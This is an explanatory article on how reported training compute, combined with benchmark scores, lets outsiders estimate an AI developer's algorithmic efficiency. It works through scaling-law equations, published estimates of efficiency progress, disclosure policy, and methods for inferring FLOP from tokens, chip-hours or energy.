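# What reported training compute reveals about an AI developer's algorithmic efficiency

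## What is reported about a training run, and why might it be sensitive?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some developers publish this number, and some laws require developers to report it to an authority, but most of the largest companies keep it private. The number can be commercially sensitive even though it doesn't describe how the developer built the model. Anyone with access to the finished model can test how good it is and use the results, together with the number, to estimate how efficiently the developer turns computation into ability. AI companies guard information about their efficiency closely, because a company that needs less computation than its competitors for the same result can use the computation it saves to train a better model.

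### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. All of this is multiplication and addition on specialised chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two decimal numbers. The count is the total number of operations, not the number per second.

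The total compute for training a standard model is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, an approximation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier research. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) puts the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year, about a thousand times higher. Pilz, Heim and Brown write that GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

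A training run is one execution of this process from start to finish. Developers carry out many small runs as experiments before they commit to a large final one, and a published figure often covers only the final run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, reproduces one of the few detailed accounts, IBM's breakdown for a small model that cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for trial runs to find good settings, $2 million for the final run of pretraining (the long first stage on general text) and $2 million for post-training (the later stages that shape a text predictor into a useful product). The final pretraining run was therefore only a fifth of the total cost. When a developer uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the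 count also usually leaves out the computation that went into the stronger model.

The index includes separate disclosures for each company's final-run compute, its compute including research and experiments, the duration, the type and number of chips, the energy, carbon and water, and the cost. The final-run compute matters most here.

### Capability and the scaling law

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of programming problems. A model's observed capability is what outsiders can measure with benchmarks. Single benchmarks quickly become less useful as models approach the maximum score, so researchers also combine them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that places models on one numerical scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

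Capability rises with training compute in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute, with the model and its data enlarged to match, improves performance by a fairly steady step. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gives an invented example that uses dollars instead of FLOP, in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and was among the researchers who first documented the pattern. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that his group first measured these trends when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would hold up to $10 billion.

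Performance improves steadily with compute when it is averaged over many tasks. Pilz and colleagues point out that particular abilities, such as three-digit addition, sometimes appear abruptly after a small increase in compute. An estimate based on one narrow test is therefore less reliable than one based on a broad score.

### Efficiency, effective compute and the compute multiplier

Two developers with the same training compute can end up with models of different quality, because one may have a better model design, cleaner data or a better training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute.

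*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares the number of operations that successive image-recognition designs needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That factor depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its makers had stopped there, the same method would have given a factor of 30.

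That experiment was possible because the designs were public and took little compute to retrain. Nobody can do the same with a competitor's largest model. Hernandez and Brown also describe using a scaling law to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to match the newer model's performance. That amount is the newer model's effective compute.

Suppose developer A, whose methods are typical of the industry, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it scores 70 on a broad benchmark. Developer B's model also scores 70, but B used only 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount A's methods would have required for that score. B's compute multiplier is its effective compute divided by the compute it actually used, which is 3. In practice, the comparison uses a baseline curve instead of a single developer A. The curve relates compute to capability across many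 models whose compute outsiders know.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses "effective compute" more broadly to include the falling price of chips, so a developer can also gain effective compute by buying cheaper hardware. Amodei's dollar curves include falling chip prices too. The narrower sense, which counts only methods and data, is the useful one for working out what a FLOP figure reveals, because FLOP counts already exclude price.

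The meaning of a multiplier also depends on the date of its baseline. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute required to reach a set level of language-model performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the requirement falls to a third in about 13 months. A developer with a multiplier of 3 over models from a year earlier is therefore only keeping up, while a multiplier of 3 over models from the same month would be a considerable lead.

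### The missing term

The calculation requires the baseline curve, the model's capability and its training compute. Researchers can build the baseline from models whose compute is public. Capability is hard to hide once a company sells access to a model, and companies rarely want to hide it because good scores help sell the product. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they examined published capability evaluations, while only IBM and the business-software company Writer published the compute of the final run. The published evaluations have flaws (no company reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions), but customers can run their own tests. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders lack a measure of its capability as well.

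Compute is the remaining unknown, so the figure can be worth withholding even though it has no technical content. It is useful to an outsider because developers appear to differ a great deal in their methods. If they all used the same ones, an outsider could infer a model's compute from its score, and reporting it would add nothing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in compute, which was close to 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from improvements that all developers share. But it also finds that the compute behind a given capability varies between developers by a factor of up to 61. A score alone is therefore a poor guide to compute, and a reported figure removes much of the uncertainty. The paper finds large variation between models from the same developer too, so one model's score and compute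 may partly reflect luck or the model's speciality.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides an example of this calculation. Its technical paper on the model DeepSeek-V3 reported a training cost of about $6 million. Amodei, a competitor with a stake in the argument, took that figure at face value. He assumed that the cost of a given quality of model falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models. He therefore wrote that a cost roughly eight times below that of American models from the year before would be "on trend". His calculation did not use DeepSeek's engineering innovations, which he admired and described separately. He was less exact about his own company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing only that it cost "a few $10M's".

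### The size of a gain and the method behind it

A compute figure could reveal two things that discussions often conflate. One is the size of an efficiency gain, for example that developer B needs a third of the usual compute. The other is the method that produced the gain, meaning the change to the model, the data or the training procedure that a competitor could copy.

A model's training compute and capability, reported together, are direct evidence of the size of a developer's efficiency gain. They are very little evidence of the methods behind it, because many combinations of methods lead to the same multiplier. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Six separate 1.2x improvements would multiply to almost exactly 3x, and so would one of 2x and another of 1.5x. Real improvements also overlap, which makes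 the calculation harder. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) scales down the combined gain of several innovations after experiments on how they interact.

Spies want AI developers' methods. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* reports Amodei's remark that some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and amount to "a few lines of code". A FLOP count does not contain those lines, but it could help someone decide whose code is worth stealing, which is a real but lesser harm.

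Google withheld its compute figure. It told the transparency index that specific FLOP numbers, along with parameter counts, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also had to describe the model's architecture and summarise its training data. The claim that these details together would reveal Google's method is more plausible than the claim that compute alone would, since each added detail rules out some of the ways a developer could have reached a given efficiency multiplier. But this makes it a weaker objection to reporting compute alone. Anthropic's position is harder to assess, because the company gave the same stock sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 items in the index.

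Trade secret law does not clearly protect training compute figures. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three conditions: the information must not be generally known, its holder must gain economic value from that fact, and the holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A compute figure that only a few employees know seems to meet the first and third. Whether it meets the second is debatable, and depends on how much a competitor would gain from learning the size of an efficiency lead without learning its source. The law also excludes information that others can readily find out, so a company would have a weaker claim if analysts could already estimate its compute closely from its chips and electricity. Most such claims are never tested. The article notes, about source code, that companies simply assert secrecy and that nobody can check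 the assertion without some form of disclosure.

### Who might read the figure, and who gets to see it

Rival developers are the obvious readers, since they have the benchmark data, the staff and a compute figure of their own for comparison. Governments have a different interest. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that states may try to slow a rival country by restricting its access to chips, and that better algorithms weaken such restrictions by reducing the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Evidence that a foreign developer has a high multiplier therefore helps a government considering export controls judge whether they can work.

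Investors also read these figures, and sometimes misread them. After DeepSeek's next model, R1, drew wide attention, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, a reaction Amodei called baffling. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America's analysts called DeepSeek's $5.58 million claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. Anyone who compared the figure with American companies' total spending was comparing a final run with a whole research programme.

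Regulators want compute figures mainly as a warning sign, because a model trained with an unusually large amount of compute is more likely to have new and possibly dangerous abilities. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, recommend that the largest developers share information with governments for this reason. The figures also help regulators estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is useful if they rely on a compute limit, since they need to know whether developers are reaching the same capabilities with compute well below it.

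These readers do not all need the same kind of access. A developer that publishes its compute gives the figure to all of them and cannot take it back. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and withheld the figure the following year, but Wan and colleagues reprint the old number in the 2025 index. A confidential report to an authority lets its staff do the calculation without giving competitors and investors any new information. Publication also ends any trade secret claim to the number, because it is then generally known, while a confidential filing does not necessarily end the claim.

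The European Union's AI Act favours confidential reporting over publication. Wan and colleagues write that it requires little public transparency from model developers in particular, and that the accompanying Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. Confidential reporting has its own security risk, because an authority that collects figures from several developers holds in one place what is needed to compare them. Amodei believes foreign intelligence services are already targeting AI companies, and they would have reason to target that authority too.

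## How is efficiency calculated from a compute figure and a benchmark score?

An outsider can calculate a model's compute multiplier with one short equation, using its benchmark scores, its training compute and a baseline curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method in detail. Its five researchers work at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI trends, and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which paid for the study. They wanted to measure how fast the whole field improves, but the same steps produce an estimate for one model from one company.

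### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The equation requires a single capability number for each model, but a single benchmark rarely provides a usable one. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of which word a pronoun refers to, so their scores wouldn't distinguish their capabilities either.

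Ho, Denain and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the model's score follows from the gap between them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%, and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores flatten out near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it, so the curve can describe models for which a test is much too hard or much too easy. Exam statisticians use a closely related equation from item response theory to rate people's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty.

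The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer. They adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. Models with results on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks on one scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty. A stretched or shifted version of the scale would match the data equally well, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

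C therefore has no natural unit, and only differences between models are meaningful. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a C of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high-effort setting has 2.65. The C of the best available models rose by about 0.55 a year. A single number can't capture all the differences in models' abilities. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their C predicts, and worse on one that involves images. But C explains 85% of the variation in an outside measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.

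Epoch AI still publishes scores from this method, rescaled as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI software progress* lists results from September 2026, including 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the capability half of the calculation is available even for very recent models.

### Separating compute from methods

The study then connects capability to training compute:

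C = k ln F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k sets how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. With k at 0.168, the study's central value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's C, and doubling it adds 0.12. The remaining term, b, is the capability that compute doesn't account for. Better algorithms or better data would raise b, allowing a model to reach the same C with less F. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, each recipe is a straight line, and better methods move the line up without changing its slope.

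Because b is a remainder, it includes everything the equation omits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this way of measuring algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that added capital and labour do not explain. Economists read the residual as productivity, but it also contains measurement errors. Likewise, a model can have a high b because its developer found a better architecture or because someone underestimated its compute.

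k is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting one line through all of them attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this as a check and got a k of 0.22, which they expected to be too high. For their main result they looked for model families, sets of models of different sizes that one developer built with the same algorithms and data. Only the scale changes within a family, so the slope of the line is a cleaner estimate of k.

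After removing distilled models, the researchers had enough public data for only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 respectively, with a mean of 0.168. The main result therefore relies on twelve models from one company to convert between capability and compute. The researchers could not explain why the value for Llama 3.1 was so much lower than the other two. They trust it less, but had no strong reason to drop it.

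Once k is known, b for any model with known compute is C minus k ln F. Among non-distilled models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of Δb lets a developer reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. With k = 0.168, exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so by this estimate the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement (1x) to 50x a year. A low k raises it in two ways. It attributes less of the observed progress to growing compute and therefore more to b, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Llama 2's k gives 4x a year, with an interval of 1 to 10, while Llama 3.1's gives 20x, with an interval of 7 to 50. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to 9x.

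### From the whole field to one developer

To compare two models, write the equation once for each and subtract. The k ln F terms combine into the ratio of the two compute figures, and the multiplier of the new model over the baseline model is:

multiplier = exp(ΔC/k) × (baseline compute ÷ new model's compute)

ΔC is the difference in capability. The exponential times the baseline compute is the new model's effective compute.

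In a hypothetical case, a baseline model trained on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a C of 2.10, and a different company's model has a C of 2.40, a gap of 0.30. With k at 0.168, the exponential is about 6, so the baseline's methods would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 2.40. If the company reports that it also used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its multiplier is 6. If it reports 2 × 10²⁶, five times as much, its multiplier is 1.2, and nearly all of its advantage in capability came from scale.

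The table repeats the calculation with each family's k.

| Source of k | k | Capability gained from 10x compute | Multiplier if the company reports 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Multiplier if it reports 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Mean of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

With the smaller figure, the company is far more efficient than the baseline developer for every k, though how much more is uncertain. With the larger figure, it might be anywhere from somewhat less efficient to more than twice as efficient.

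Benchmark tests establish only the product of compute and multiplier, about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this example. A company could reach that product with a multiplier of 6 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiplier of 1.2 and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or any pair in between with the same product. The model would be equally capable in each case, so the compute figure is needed to determine which pair is correct. Each doubling of the reported figure halves the calculated multiplier, whatever the value of k.

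If two models have the same capability, ΔC is zero, the exponential equals 1, and the multiplier is the ratio of the two compute figures. The value of k therefore matters little when the models are closely matched, but a lot when an analyst compares a new model with a much weaker baseline.

According to Ho, Denain and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the two models are treated as equally capable, GPT-5 has an efficiency multiplier of 5 over Grok 4. The study's own scores put GPT-5 slightly ahead, at 2.65 to 2.51, and even that small gap raises the multiplier to between 10 and 16, depending on k. The researchers use the pair to warn against reading the fivefold compute gap as one month of progress, which would imply that efficiency improves by 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year.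 The gap is a difference between two companies, so it is weak evidence of how fast the field is improving.

### Allowing for the age of the baseline

A multiplier over an old baseline includes improvements that the whole field has made since, so an analyst divides it by the field's efficiency gain over that period.

Suppose the baseline model is a year old and the field's algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. A typical developer would now get a multiplier of 6, so the company that reported 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is average. The company that reported 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with its multiplier of 1.2, needed about five times as much compute as a typical developer would today. If the baseline were only six months old, the expected gain would be about 2.4x, and the company with the multiplier of 6 would be roughly 2.4 times as efficient as a typical developer.

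The result depends heavily on the assumed annual rate. At 3x a year, the company with a multiplier of 6 over a year-old baseline is twice as efficient as its contemporaries, but at 20x a year it needs more than three times as much compute as they do. Researchers have published estimates at both rates, which differ partly because they measure different things.

### Published rates of progress

Most later work starts from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of a little under 3x a year. The researchers measured how accurately 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in standard Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text, rather than using modern benchmarks. They started with a scaling law that relates prediction error to the number of parameters and training tokens,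 then let each parameter and token count for more every year, so that one modern parameter could be equivalent to several old ones. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast their value grows.

The study covers only pretraining. It leaves out post-training, where much of the recent improvement has happened, including the methods that teach models to reason at length before they answer. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, its joint first author, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026. He reports a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower because of this assumption. The Rosetta Stone method is better suited to measuring differences between developers, since it calculates b separately for each model.

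Its higher figure of 6x may partly reflect its later data. The study found a possible break in April 2024, when the annual gain in frontier capability rose from 0.35 to 0.69. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts frontier training compute growth at about 5x a year since 2020, which at a k of 0.168 would add about 0.27 a year to capability. Subtracting that from each gain leaves the equivalent of about 1.6x a year before the break and about 12x after it. These figures are rough because compute may not have grown at the same rate in both periods. Also, every model that set a record from October 2024 was a reasoning model, and F doesn't count the much greater computation these models use to answer each question. Still, such a break would explain why estimates from older models are low and those from recent models are high.

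The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates what it calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after a model first reaches it. The method does not use k. For each of several score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the researcher found the first model to pass and each later model that passed with less compute than any before it. A line through those models gives the annual fall in compute at that threshold.

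The median across the thresholds was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to the thresholds the researcher thought most reliable was nearly 60x. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such rates arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time corresponds to about 40x a year.

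The results for individual thresholds vary widely. The full post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives about 2x a year for one threshold and about 30,000x for another. Grok 3 and a Claude model trained with far less compute reached the latter threshold about a week apart, an implausibly short time for methods to improve by an order of magnitude. A commenter argued that such numbers discredited the method, and that compute-heavy models like Grok 3 were driving the result. When the researcher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter then withdrew the claim about those models.

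The researcher and the commenter also disagreed less than their exchange suggested. The researcher expected efficiency to improve 20x a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Both forecast the least compute needed in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from the year before with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researcher's forecast was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, and the commenter's was about 3 × 10²³, a thirteenth as much. The commenter still thought this kind of measurement overstates progress, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models for the benchmarks.

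Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, since a follower can learn from the leader's model or train directly on its outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The MIRI analysis deliberately includes distilled models because followers use them. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate, although adding them back changed it only from 6x to 5x. They also ran a version of the catch-up calculation on their own data and got a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x, but put it in an appendix because they had too few models to trust it. The MIRI post criticises that decision because the method they preferred uses only twelve models for k.

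Which kind of rate to use depends on the model. If a company matches a year-old frontier model with a sixth of the compute, it looks typical of the industry against the 6x frontier rate but slow against a catch-up rate of 20x. If its model sets a new capability record, catch-up rates don't apply, because no earlier model has reached that level. An analyst then has to extend the baseline upwards with k and use the frontier rate.

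A third group of results questions whether a single annual rate exists. The equation assumes that better methods raise b and leave k alone, which makes the saving the same at every scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contradict this for one of the field's biggest changes, the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which current language models use. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The transformer's line is steeper, so k changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the experiments account for a gain of 6,930x between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2x a year, but that only about 2.6x of the total, or 1.09x a year, is independent of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the usual model, in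 which algorithmic progress multiplies compute equally at all scales, is misspecified. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had too little data to test for it.

### Estimates from 2026

Most of the estimates published in 2026 reweigh these earlier measurements. Epoch AI's survey estimates about 10x a year when all training compute is counted, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho describes this as a best guess that might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study and gives 2x to 6x, so a regulator using its figure would have a much slower baseline than one using Epoch AI's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of 6x for modern models, then multiplies algorithmic gains by the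 growth in hardware and investment to reach a deliberately cautious 10x a year for effective compute. Since it has compute for the largest training runs growing about 4x a year, that total leaves only about 2.5x for algorithms.

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, also arrives at about 2.5x a year, but that figure is an average of running and training efficiency. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance, which improved about 3.2x a year after an adjustment for cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, including the 1.09x above. Tadepalli wants to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do if AI systems did the research, and running costs matter more than training costs for that question. Because half the average measures running costs, it is a poor baseline for interpreting a training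 compute report.

Published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli's paper also finds that this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips, more than all the other inputs combined. The paper calls for better data from frontier models. Training compute is some of the scarcest of that data, so a company that reports its figure also improves the baseline against which outsiders judge every other company.

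## Can token counts, run duration or energy stand in for total compute?

A developer that withholds its FLOP total may still publish how many tokens it trained on, how long the run lasted, how much electricity it used or what it cost. Converting any of these to FLOP takes simple arithmetic and at least one other number. If outsiders know the missing numbers or can estimate them closely, they can learn the same thing about efficiency as they would from the FLOP total. Any error in those numbers carries over to the efficiency estimate.

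| Reported quantity | Conversion to FLOP | What outsiders usually lack | How they bound it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6 × active parameters × tokens | Active parameters | Price and speed of the finished model, scaling laws |
| Duration | Chips × peak speed × utilisation × time | Number of chips, utilisation | Announced cluster sizes, typical utilisation |
| Chip-hours | Chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilisation | Utilisation | Typical range of 30–50% |
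| Energy | Energy ÷ power per chip gives chip-hours, then as above | What the total covers, type of chip, utilisation | Rated power and typical overheads |
| Cost | Cost ÷ price of a chip-hour gives chip-hours, then as above | What the total covers, price paid, utilisation | Rental prices |

### Tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the factor of 6 comes from. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

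The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) give the same formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper about multilingual training data, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active ones. Using the total would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 31.

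A token count alone is a poor measure of compute. Every model in the GPT-3 family trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), but their parameter counts range from 125 million to 175 billion, and the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest.

When the parameter count is secret, outsiders can guess it from the finished model's price and speed. A model uses its active parameters for every token it produces, so a large one tends to be slower and more expensive to run. But the price also includes the seller's margin, and the speed depends on the chips and on how many customers share them, so the guess is rough at best.

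Scaling laws offer another way to guess total compute from a token count. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between model size and number of tokens. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports small-scale experiments in which the best number of tokens grew with compute to the power of 0.53. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the best balance under Meta's fit was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. If a developer keeps to this balance, twice as many tokens implies about 3.7 times the compute. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest model, from which the rule would give about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 10% too low.

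The rule greatly overestimates the compute of smaller models. *UberWeb* lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the rule's estimate for that model would be about 44 times too high. Meta trained its small models well past the recommended balance because this makes them better without making them more expensive to run. A token count therefore works better as a rough ceiling on compute than as an estimate of it, unless outsiders have good reason to think the model is its developer's largest.

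A developer that publishes both its token count and its FLOP total also reveals roughly how many parameters its model has, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing the FLOP total by six times the token count gives 406 billion parameters, close to the 405 billion Meta announced. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same division gives the number of active parameters.

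### Duration and chip-hours

The other main route to FLOP goes through the hardware. The European Commission writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation is always well below 100% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

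H, the chip's peak speed, is public once the type of chip is known, but it depends on the precision of the numbers the chip uses. Nvidia lists a peak for its H100 chip of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its model database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Published rates vary more widely, from 25% for GPT-3 to a reported 62% for one of Google's systems.

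The duration is nearly useless without N, the number of chips. A three-month run could use a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Outsiders usually take N from what companies announce about their data centres, which can be misleading. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cluster of 24,000 chips, but the largest model used at most 16,000 of them, so assuming that Meta used the whole cluster would overestimate compute by half. Epoch AI based its figures for Grok 4 largely on public statements from xAI, which it calls "often vague", and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. It puts estimates of that kind in its least certain category, where the true value could be 31 times higher or lower.

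Some developers report chip-hours, as DeepSeek did for V3, which combine the number of chips and the length of the run. If the developer also names the chip, only utilisation is missing from the compute estimate. Utilisation is usually 30–50%, so the highest estimate is about 1.7 times the lowest.

That range is sometimes wrong too. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the token formula, a model this small would need to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, and that is three times the highest count among the Commission's other examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work other than training that model on text.

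### Llama 3.1 405B by both routes

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for an outsider to calculate its compute in both ways. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This equals the total in Meta's report, but Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match isn't an independent check.

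For the hardware route, Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's description of the model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (The page also gives 39.3 million, which is the total for all three sizes.) At peak speed, those hours would amount to

30.84 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Assuming 30–50% utilisation gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure is within that range, but the upper end is about 45% too high.

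Utilisation can also be worked out from the two figures, because 3.8 × 10²⁵ divided by 1.1 × 10²⁶ is about 35%. Meta reported utilisation separately, which allows a check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% during a late stage with very long passages of text. Interruptions took up just under a tenth of the time, which lowers those rates to roughly 34–39%. A company that publishes both its FLOP total and its chip-hours therefore discloses its utilisation, even if it doesn't report it.

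The 35% utilisation estimate is probably slightly low because the token formula leaves out some of the work in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the passage. This work grows with the length of the passage. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for this model to process a passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives. With that count, total compute is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and utilisation is about 38%. Towards the end of training, Meta also used around 800 billion tokens in longer passages, which took more compute per token.

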